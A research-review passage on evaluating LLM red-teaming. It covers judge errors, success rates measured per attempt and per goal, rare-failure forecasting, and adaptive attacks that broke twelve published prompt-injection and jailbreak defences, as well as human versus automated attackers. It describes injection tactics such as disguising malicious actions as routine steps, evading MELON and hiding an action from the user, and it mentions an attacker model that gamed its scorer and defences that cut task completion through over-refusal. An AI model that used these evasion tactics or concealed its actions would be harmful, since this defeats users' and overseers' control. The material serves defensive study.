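An attacker trained on a judge's verdicts gets the same reward for a real success as for a failure the judge wrongly counts as one. Suppose a real jailbreak gets the tutor to write an essay on 5 per cent of tries. Asking for a detailed outline never produces an essay, but the judge mistakes the outline for one 40 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning will push the attacker towards asking for outlines, because that is rewarded eight times as often.

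An attacker that learns nothing can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Best-of-N makes thousands of attempts, and the judge may wrongly count any of them as a success, so Hughes and colleagues checked the apparent successes by hand. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the methods tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were real successes.

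That correction is rough because a goal may have several flagged replies, and only one has to be real. If each reply has an independent 22 per cent chance of being real, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of ten is. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the judge keeps making the same mistake about a goal, since all ten could then be false.

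Some attacks use the judge's verdict directly to guide their search. GCG-REINFORCE, a version of gradient-based suffix search, adjusts the suffix to produce replies that a judge considers harmful. When a judge called JailJudge scored Llama 3.1 8B's replies to this attack, it gave a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a harmless one only 48 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Across the attacks that the researchers followed, human raters didn't consistently find the replies more harmful after further optimisation.

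Developers add filters to block the loopholes they know about. For example, Wallace and colleagues ban jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material. Without this filter, an attacker could paste in a complete forbidden essay and ask for a French translation, and a judge that reads only the reply would report a success. Wallace and colleagues also ban implausible conversations, which probably excludes some strange messages that a real attacker could send.

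Other filters examine the reply. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier study whose judge had flagged replies that contained only a marker for unknown text or the end of a message. The researchers in that study removed these replies before calculating the success rate.

Using a second judge for the final score is a safeguard only if the two judges make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges often made the same ones, so even a unanimous verdict could be wrong. For three of the four judges, accuracy fell from 51–59 per cent to 17–30 per cent on replies that all the other judges had misjudged.

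Human review works better if the judge first filters the replies. In the earlier example, people would have to read 2,440 replies instead of 100,000, and could remove all the false successes. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks by human red teamers against GPT-5.6, they found this way that the only apparent success was a grading error, which left the model with a perfect score. But checking only the reported successes can never raise the success rate. To find the 50 real successes that the judge missed, people would also have to read a sample of the apparent failures.

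### Comparing different targets

Judge errors can make equally vulnerable targets look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two targets actually succeed and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, but the judge's results give success rates of 46 and 60 per cent. This would happen if the judge caught 76 per cent of successes and wrongly counted 16 per cent of failures as successes on the first target, but caught 90 per cent and wrongly counted 30 per cent on the second.

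A judge can make more errors on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often marked one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target model and attack method.

The goals also have to describe something the target shouldn't do. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a well-known collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests. They also reviewed ten of its requests about political activities and found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A judge may correctly report that the target complied with the other nine, but that compliance is weak evidence that the target is unsafe.

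### Success per attempt and within many attempts

Even with a perfect judge, the success rates per attempt and per goal can be far apart, especially when the attacker gets many tries. If each try at a goal has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of breaking that goal within $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63 per cent. But if 1 per cent is an average across all goals, the share of goals that testers achieve in 100 tries each depends on how the successes are spread across the goals, so it may not be 63 per cent.

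| How the 1% average arises | Goals broken within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance per try | 63% |
| Half the goals have a 2% chance, and the rest never succeed | 43% |
| One goal in ten has a 10% chance, and the rest never succeed | 10% |
| One goal in a hundred always succeeds, and the rest never do | 1% |

All four rows have the same success rate per attempt, but in the last row the developer has a few specific faults to fix, while in the first the model will eventually fail on almost any request.

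Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they asked Llama 2 models the same 100 harmful questions under different settings. As they made the models' word choice more random, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest settings. But many questions that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working, so the share that worked at least once in 49 tries rose considerably.

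Comparisons between attacks often mix success rates for a single try with success rates over many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89 per cent success for its own method, which varied the target model's settings, and 31 per cent for gradient-based suffix search. The first method had 392 tries at each goal, while the second had one final try. With 392 tries, even a question with a 1 per cent chance of success per try would succeed at least once 98 per cent of the time.

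Repeating the plain request is a useful baseline for judging a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each of 160 requests 50 times at a high level of randomness, and Llama 2 7B complied at least once with 83 per cent of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model reached 88 per cent with about 50 tries, although that study used a different judge.

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly marking each failed attempt as a success, and its errors are independent, then after 100 tries it will report at least one success on about 87 per cent of goals, even if the target never misbehaves. A judge that works well for single attempts may therefore be useless for counting how many goals are broken within 100 attempts.

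A tester may also want to know how reliable a particular attack is. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times in fresh conversations and calculating its success rate.

### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may test a thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive millions. If no test prompt causes a failure, the observed success rate is zero, but it probably won't stay at zero after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of failures after release from how close each test prompt came to causing a failure.

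A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. A tester can estimate it by sampling many replies to the prompt. For a specific unwanted text, the tester can instead calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. The tester can then measure probabilities far too small to show up in a sample of replies.

The forecast has four steps:

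1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ reaches, the line is

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\psi_n+b,$$

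where the fit determines $a$ and $b$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, gives some reason to expect a straight line for sufficiently rare prompts.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that the riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies $-\log p$ by two thirds, where $p$ is the riskiest prompt's chance of failure. If this pattern continues, the developer should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail about one time in 60, although the test would probably have shown no failures.

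Many small risks can also add up. If users send $n$ prompts and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. A million prompts with a one-in-a-million chance each give a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure, even though no single prompt is an effective attack.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An attacker model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 900 requests to forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 requests was to succeed, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time.

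Over all test sizes, the figure was 72 per cent and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28 per cent of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes badly wrong. It underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

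The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap attacker that could write many prompts and a more expensive one that wrote fewer but better prompts. The forecasts were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the attacker that won more often. When the choice made a difference of more than a factor of 100, they were right 79 per cent of the time.

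Most of the tests measured the probability of one exact text, which avoids the judge's errors but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. A smaller test used sampled replies and a keyword search instead. Its forecasts were also fairly accurate, but it needed far more computing. Sampling brings back the problem of false successes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, every prompt will appear to fail at least about 0.1 per cent of the time, and the rarest failures will be impossible to measure.

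Later work tries to make sampling more efficient. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study rare harmful replies to a given prompt. A forum post on the same problem, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, describes their approach as importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution in which failures are more common and giving each failure less weight to compensate. According to the post, this makes sampling 10 to 20 times as efficient, and the post's own method does better. More efficient sampling would improve the measurements that go into a forecast but wouldn't make the extrapolation itself more reliable.

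That extrapolation assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model will receive after release, and that users don't adapt to its replies. Jones and colleagues suggest getting representative prompts from past conversations or a small trial release. This may work for ordinary users, but a determined attacker will look for prompts that ordinary users would never send. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while forecasting from a thousand prompts to a billion would require six.

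## Fixed test sets compared with attacks made afresh

A developer who relies on a static benchmark assumes that its attacks resemble the ones the model will face. This assumption gets weaker as the benchmark ages, because attackers change their methods and developers train their models on well-known attacks.

### What a fixed test offers

With a fixed test, only the model changes between runs. If the homework tutor refused 190 of 200 saved requests last month and refuses 170 today, the latest update has probably damaged something, and the developer learns this within minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a similar drop on a set of difficult conversations. The new models did about as well as earlier ones in most categories, but acceptable responses in the "gore" category fell from 80 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 71 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the new flagship, and to about 60 per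 cent for the two smaller new models.

A shared test also lets teams compare results, which was barely possible in red teaming before 2024. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine ways of evaluating attacks in earlier papers. The length of the target's reply, which nobody had standardised, could change the success rate by up to 30 per cent. HarmBench fixed that length, the judge and a list of 510 harmful behaviors, of which 110 involve images. They then ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every method did badly against at least one model, though every model was vulnerable to at least one method. A developer who tried only one method could therefore have reached very different conclusions depending on which one they chose.

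HarmBench fixes the target behaviors and the judge, but each method generates its own attacks, so the benchmark goes out of date more slowly than a list of saved prompts. The list of behaviors is public, so it can still leak into training. Mazeika and colleagues reserved 410 of the behaviors for final tests and told researchers not to tune their systems on them, but this rule depends on trust. HarmBench is still in use, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends it for repeated rounds of safety training.

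*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a popular equivalent for agents. It simulates office work, team chat, travel booking and banking. In each setting, an agent has to complete a user's task with software tools, and some of the text it reads contains an injection. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, so 40 office tasks and six goals produce 240 cases, and the four settings together produce 629. Short programs check what the agent changed, such as whether it sent money to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They also count how many user tasks the agent completes, because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing.

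AgentDojo's standard attack is a message telling the agent that it must do another task first. In 2024, the benchmark's built-in attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25 per cent of cases. Less capable models were often harder to attack, perhaps because they couldn't carry out the attacker's task either.

Debenedetti and colleagues expected researchers to extend AgentDojo with attacks adapted to each new defence, and they made this easy to do. The benchmark has grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models. But several developers have tested their defences only on the attacks that came with AgentDojo.

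### How fixed attacks lose their value

A test no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score close to 100 per cent. Wallace and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and that GPT-5.6 scored above 97 per cent on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks for indirect injection.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, argue that security benchmarks go out of date even faster than academic ones because they replay attacks that people wrote for older models. Their benchmark contains 2,679 attacks from a public contest. They keep most of the attack texts private, which makes it harder to train models on them, and plan to hold new contests every quarter.

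Replacing an outdated test makes it harder to compare results over time, which loses some of the benefit of a fixed test. When OpenAI's standard tests for forbidden content became "relatively saturated", the company built a harder set from cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set don't represent ordinary use, and that changes to its policies, graders and data make most scores from earlier reports unsuitable for comparison.

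A near-perfect score on a fixed test set can mean either that the model has become robust or that the attacks are out of date. Finding out which requires new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 Mini on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The benchmark's standard attack never succeeded, but an automated search that adapted its attacks to the model's responses succeeded in 75 per cent of the cases.

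### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

That comparison was part of a much larger test, for which Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, collected twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates close to zero, using either saved attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

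Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the text so the model can tell what to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that try to spot malicious text.

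The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the request can't be the cause, so MELON flags an injection.

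Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of one loop: propose some candidates, score them, select the best and update the method. They used four kinds of attacker:

- **Gradient-based.** This was the suffix search from 2023, which needs the model's internals. The researchers consider such methods unreliable for language models and used it only on RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model without safety training wrote an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions for each case, and training then updated its weights.
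- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attacks, eight at a time, with feedback from the target and a critic model. As in Rainbow Teaming, a grid preserved the best attack of each type, here sorted by length and diversity. The search could query the target up to 800 times per case.
- **Human.** More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the automated method they thought would work best on each defence and checked the successes by hand. The check was necessary because the reinforcement-learning attacker had learned to exploit the StruQ test's scoring by repeating a phrase many times, which makes any language model likely to echo it.

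The table shows their results for the seven defences they combined with different models on AgentDojo. "Fixed" is the success rate of the benchmark's standard attack, and "search" is the share of cases the search broke within its query budget. The last two columns are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and show the median number of queries before the first success (excluding cases the search never broke) and the share of ordinary user tasks completed.

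| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 46 | 39% |
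| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 20 | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. On HarmBench, reinforcement learning succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers. The gradient method succeeded 96 per cent of the time against RPO. StruQ failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got past the detector every time and made the target do a different task with over 80 per cent accuracy.

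Many of the successful attacks presented the malicious action as a routine step towards the user's own goal. Prompt Sandwiching gives little protection against this because it only reminds the model of that goal. The classifiers had trouble detecting these attacks because, out of context, the text looks like an ordinary office notice. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without a description of how MELON works. With a full description, it soon found attacks that applied during the real task but not during the summary, and the rate rose to 95 per cent.

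### The human contest

Contestants attacked AgentDojo scenarios through a web page. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They succeeded in every scenario, and Nasr and colleagues counted 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. This compares many people with a single run of one program, and the researchers think several independent runs would have helped the search considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

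The contest's success rates per attempt are a poor measure of the defences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 9.3 per cent of attempts succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8 per cent with it. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Different people may have tried each version, and because the prizes rewarded short attacks, people who had already succeeded kept submitting new ones.

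### What the twelve failures prove

One successful attack disproves a claim that a defence stops attacks of that kind. Nasr and colleagues' results therefore show that near-zero success rates on saved attacks can provide almost no evidence of robustness, even when the developers measured them correctly. An adaptive test that fails to find an attack is better evidence, but not proof, since a stronger attacker might succeed.

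The results don't show that every possible defence will fail. The researchers left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because injections can't change the plan and would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit only a limited range of tasks.

The study also leaves open how much harder a defence makes an attack, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken and gave their attackers ample computing power. Their query counts give a rough idea. Spotlighting barely raised the median number of queries for Gemini, from 13 to 14. PIGuard raised it to 46, and the search failed in 29 per cent of cases, but PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. An attacker with only twenty tries might give up against PIGuard. One without access to the target's responses, or to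 the confidence scores that the researchers obtained from the classifiers, would probably need many more tries.

### Five results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by GPT-Red, then tested it with both old and new attacks. Wallace and colleagues report the results below, some in their paper and some in the announcement.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
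|---|---|---|
| Replayed indirect injections | People in the 2025 contest | None, after correcting one grading error |
| Fresh indirect injections in the same contest's scenarios | GPT-Red, which could practise on GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts |
| Held-out indirect injections | The strongest saved GPT-Red attacks, plus datasets and a domain excluded from training | From 11% to just under 50% |
| Fresh direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts |
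| Saved "fake chain-of-thought" direct injections | An earlier attacker that specialised in them | 4.1% |

The perfect score in the first row is the weakest evidence of robustness, because contestants wrote those attacks against 13 older models and could not see how GPT-5.6 responded. GPT-Red could see its responses, so the failure of over 96 per cent of GPT-Red's attempts is stronger evidence than the failure of all the human attacks. However, GPT-Red's success rate of under 4 per cent is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios it could break with many tries may be much higher.

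The held-out results look much worse mainly because of how OpenAI selected the attacks. The researchers ranked a collection of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on a target model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of coding agents. Selection alone can greatly raise the measured success rate. For example, if 40 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 4 per cent, but if a tester picks the 50 most promising attempts and they include 25 of the successes, the rate for those 50 is 50 per cent.

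Some of the held-out failures may not be successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues say that mislabelled and ambiguous cases sometimes prevent any model from scoring 100 per cent. If the test also required the model to finish the user's task, as training did, some failures may be unfinished tasks.

The 0.05 per cent figure, or one attempt in 2,000, applies only to direct injections, where the attacker writes a message in the conversation, and not to attacks from a malicious web page. Even among direct injections, the saved fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded about 80 times as often. Fresh attacks are not always harder to resist than saved ones, because an attacker's average attempt may be weak, while a saved collection can consist entirely of attacks that worked well before. The results on the fake chain-of-thought set still show progress, since nearly all of these attacks had worked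 on GPT-5.1.

In the contest's scenarios, GPT-Red attacked the model without the system-level safeguards that surround it in OpenAI's products. Wallace and colleagues point out that GPT-Red's success rates are therefore higher than real attackers would achieve.

### The same attacker in training and testing

GPT-Red supplied training material for GPT-5.6 and then ran the main tests with fresh attacks. If GPT-Red never produces a kind of attack, GPT-5.6 isn't trained against it and the tests don't reveal the gap. Testing on scenarios held back from training shows whether the model can resist GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings, but not whether it can resist an attacker that uses different methods.

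HarmBench shows that a low success rate for one kind of attack can be misleading. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model called Zephyr against gradient-based suffix search, updating the attacks throughout training. When they tested it with the same kind of attack, the success rate was 5.9 per cent, compared with 31.8 and 30.2 per cent for two Llama 2 models. But averaged over all the attack methods, both Llama 2 models were more robust. The training made Zephyr harder to break with every method, but it helped less against methods that work differently from suffix search, such as PAIR and TAP.

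GPT-Red is much more versatile than suffix search, so the effect may be smaller for GPT-5.6. The existing tests can't settle this, because the fresh attacks all came from the model that had helped to train GPT-5.6. Two tests used attacks from other sources (the contest and TensorTrust, a collection from an online game about stealing passwords), but those attacks were old.

GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, but it had trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 and not against GPT-5.6, so it may have been better at exploiting the older models' weaknesses. It could practise on each target during the test, which would reduce this advantage but perhaps not remove it. A separately developed attacker with the same access to every model would give a fairer comparison between the models.

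### Checking for excessive refusals

A model can also resist attacks by refusing more requests or doing less work. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Gemini completed 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with the Protect AI and PIGuard filters, instead of 74 per cent. To check for this problem, Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and designed extra tasks to detect refusals of legitimate requests. They report that normal capabilities were unaffected and conclude that the model became more robust by resisting malicious instructions, not by refusing by default.

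They don't give any figures for over-refusal, so it's hard to know how large an increase the tasks could have detected. The check also applies only to the model, not the finished product. OpenAI says its separate safeguards against misuse of GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It acknowledges that these safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

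## Automated attackers compared with human red teamers

OpenAI used GPT-Red for most of its fresh attacks on GPT-5.6, so those tests depend on how good GPT-Red is at finding faults. One way to judge this is to compare automated attackers with skilled people, but few researchers have done so directly, and their results conflict. In 2024, people easily beat the best-known attack programs. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and people in 13 per cent. Automated attackers improved a great deal in between, but the test conditions also changed.

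### Why one success rate can mislead

Nasr and colleagues, who tested defences with both people and programs, warn against comparing the average success rates of the two. In an open contest, beginners may send most of the attacks, and some contestants submit the same text repeatedly. Suppose 100 people each attack the homework tutor ten times. Five experts each succeed on half of their attempts and the other 95 people never succeed, so the average human success rate is 2.5 per cent. A program that succeeds on 10 per cent of its attempts would look four times as good as people, although each expert succeeds five times as often as the program.

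A program can also make thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to think of one. The success rate per attempt therefore tends to favour people, while the share of attack goals achieved by the end of the test tends to favour programs. Giving both sides the same number of attempts removes the program's main advantage, and giving them the same number of hours ignores the cost of computing. The right limit depends on the purpose of the test. A developer looking for faults before a release cares about time and money, but a real attacker whose account will be blocked after twenty tries is limited by the number of attempts.

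Success rates also measure only part of what a human red team does. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests. A person who discovers one new kind of attack may help a developer more than a program that succeeds hundreds of times with a known one.

### Experienced people against six attack programs

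Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, compared experienced red teamers at Scale AI with six automated attacks, including PAIR and gradient-based suffix search. Most of the red teamers had already tested at least three leading language models before release. The targets were four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, each with a different defence. Both sides tried to get harmful answers to the same 240 HarmBench requests.

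Each person had up to 30 minutes per request in an ordinary chat window, with no limit on the number of messages. If the target gave only part of the harmful answer, a second person started over without seeing the earlier conversation. If a reviewer rejected an apparent success, a third person tried. GPT-4o then checked the successes that the reviewers had approved. A single request could therefore take up to 90 minutes of attack time, and all the requests on one defence could take up to 360 hours, although the real total was probably much lower.

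The six automated attack programs ran with HarmBench's default settings, and each put its whole attack into a single message. Two of them could use the model's internals, which the human red teamers couldn't see. Li and colleagues counted automation as successful on a request if at least one program succeeded.

On the three defences that the researchers could test with both methods, people succeeded on 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more of the requests than all six programs combined. The fourth defence, CYGNET, was a commercial system available to them only through its developer's interface. People succeeded on 70.4 per cent of the requests there, while CYGNET's developers had reported no successes for any automated attack. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these results directly because they come from different tests.

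CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than Circuit Breakers, a related defence, but human red teamers found CYGNET easier to break. A developer who relied only on the automated results might have chosen the defence that was weaker against human attackers.

About 92 per cent of the successful human attacks used more than one message. People may not have needed several, because nobody asked them to try with only one. Li and colleagues suggest testing that limit in a future experiment. But the six programs couldn't hold a conversation. The researchers left out Crescendo, an automated attack that can, because its code wasn't yet available. Meta's automated attacker GOAT, which can adapt over five turns, appeared the same year. The experiment shows that the defences of 2024 were weak against conversations, but it doesn't show how much of the human attackers' advantage came from being able to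 send several messages.

Li and colleagues estimate that human red teaming cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, and say a comparison at equal cost might have turned out differently. They reject the conclusion that human red teaming is superior.

In a smaller experiment, experienced red teamers succeeded less often than on any of the HarmBench tests. They had to recover answers to 43 questions about potentially harmful biology from a model that had gone through machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. The red teamers had no specialist training in the subject and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. People still beat the six programs combined by 25.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs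 some knowledge of biology to draw out such technical answers.

### People who wrote their own scripts

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite result in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, using data from Crucible, a public website run by Dreadnode. Its challenges ask visitors to trick chatbots into revealing a secret, or into misusing a database or another tool. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 of these challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users could type into a chat window or send messages from a program, for which the site provided example code.

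Mulla and colleagues found that people who used automation solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6 per cent for people who worked only by hand. Each person's work on a challenge counts as one attempt, even if it took several sessions. "Automation" means a script that the person ran, such as one that works through a list of variations or adjusts its next message after each reply. The study therefore compared people with and without scripts, and didn't test an independent attacker such as GPT-Red.

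The headline figure for automated efforts includes many that were partly manual. Of the 347 in the data, 160 used only scripts and succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time. The other 187 combined scripts with manual work and succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time.

The 347 automated efforts were only 5.2 per cent of the total but produced about three quarters of all attempts. An automated effort took 472.5 attempts on average, compared with 8.0 for a manual one. (Mulla and colleagues describe these as averages per session, but their 868 automated sessions would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the data. The figures add up as averages per person and challenge.) Automated efforts solved a larger share of challenges, but they took about 680 attempts for each one solved, 40 times as many as the roughly 17 that manual efforts took.

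The paper's results for each challenge suggest that people did not use scripts mainly on easy challenges. When each challenge is weighted by its number of automated efforts, the manual success rate is still about 48 per cent. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. The gap depends partly on two challenges that nobody solved by hand and that attracted unusually many scripts. Without them, the success rates are about 71 per cent for automated efforts and 54 per cent for manual ones, a difference of 17 percentage points instead of 22.

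Self-selection is harder to rule out. Users chose whether to write a script, and those who did probably had more skill or patience than the average visitor. Across the whole site, 41 per cent of users never solved a challenge. Someone who sent three messages out of curiosity and left counts as a manual failure, but few people would write a program and then give up that quickly.

The method for detecting scripts may have added to this bias. Since users didn't report whether they had automated anything, Mulla and colleagues inferred it from the logs. Their first rules labelled any session with ten requests or fewer as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated. They then used a trained classifier and two language models to judge less obvious cases. The label therefore partly measures persistence, which would help an attacker with or without a script. The researchers acknowledge that they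 probably mistook some steady human typing for automation.

Selection also favors the manual group, which gets most of the quick successes because a person who solves a challenge within minutes has no reason to write a script. People tend to automate after the easy ideas have failed, which may explain why the mixed efforts did worse than the purely automated ones. These opposing effects make it impossible to tell how many of the 22 percentage points came from automation itself. A fairer test would randomly assign people of similar skill to work with or without scripts.

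Mulla and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for their finding that people are faster by hand when they succeed. They report median times of 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 for automated ones, and describe manual work as 5.2 times as fast, but those medians imply a factor of nearly eight. They also report that automation was twice as fast as manual work on a challenge called *popcorn*, for which their table lists no manual solutions. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact factors are unreliable.

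Two examples show why scripts and human testers might suit different challenges. In the challenge *popcorn*, a chatbot had to protect one table in a database. A script sent 613 unsuccessful queries before one with a misspelled version of the table's name retrieved its contents. Few people would have continued that long. In another challenge, a person got a chatbot to reveal a secret string on the twelfth message by turning the request into a riddle. A script that only varied the wording of earlier requests might never have tried that.

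### A contest with 464 attackers

Dziemian and colleagues report the largest set of human red-teaming results on current kinds of agents, drawn from a contest held in late 2025. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, organized it with support from AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The contest included no automated attackers, but OpenAI later used its scenarios to test GPT-Red.

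Each of the 41 scenarios simulated an agent partway through a task, such as checking email, fixing code or using a website. Contestants could edit one piece of outside content, such as a marketing email in the inbox. The email might contain an injection telling the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Contestants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. They didn't know which model they faced, because the site gave the models false names in a different order for each person.

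In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid that action from the user. A program checked the first condition, and a language model checked the second. Many attacks met only the first. On Claude Opus 4.5, only 24 per cent of the attacks that caused the harmful action also met the second condition. Success rates would have been much higher if only the action had counted.

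Attacks succeeded on 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. These rates count practice attempts. Contestants could send an attack, read the agent's response and revise the attack as often as they liked before requesting a verdict. They requested only 67,634 verdicts, of which 12.8 per cent were successes. A person who practised nineteen times and then submitted one successful attack would have a success rate of 5 per cent by the contest's measure, but 100 per cent by the measure Wallace and colleagues used in training GPT-Red, which ignores practice runs.

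Whether success is measured per attempt or per scenario matters just as much. Per attempt, attacks on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Claude. But in the final results, contestants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Claude in 13 (35 per cent), a difference of less than a factor of three.

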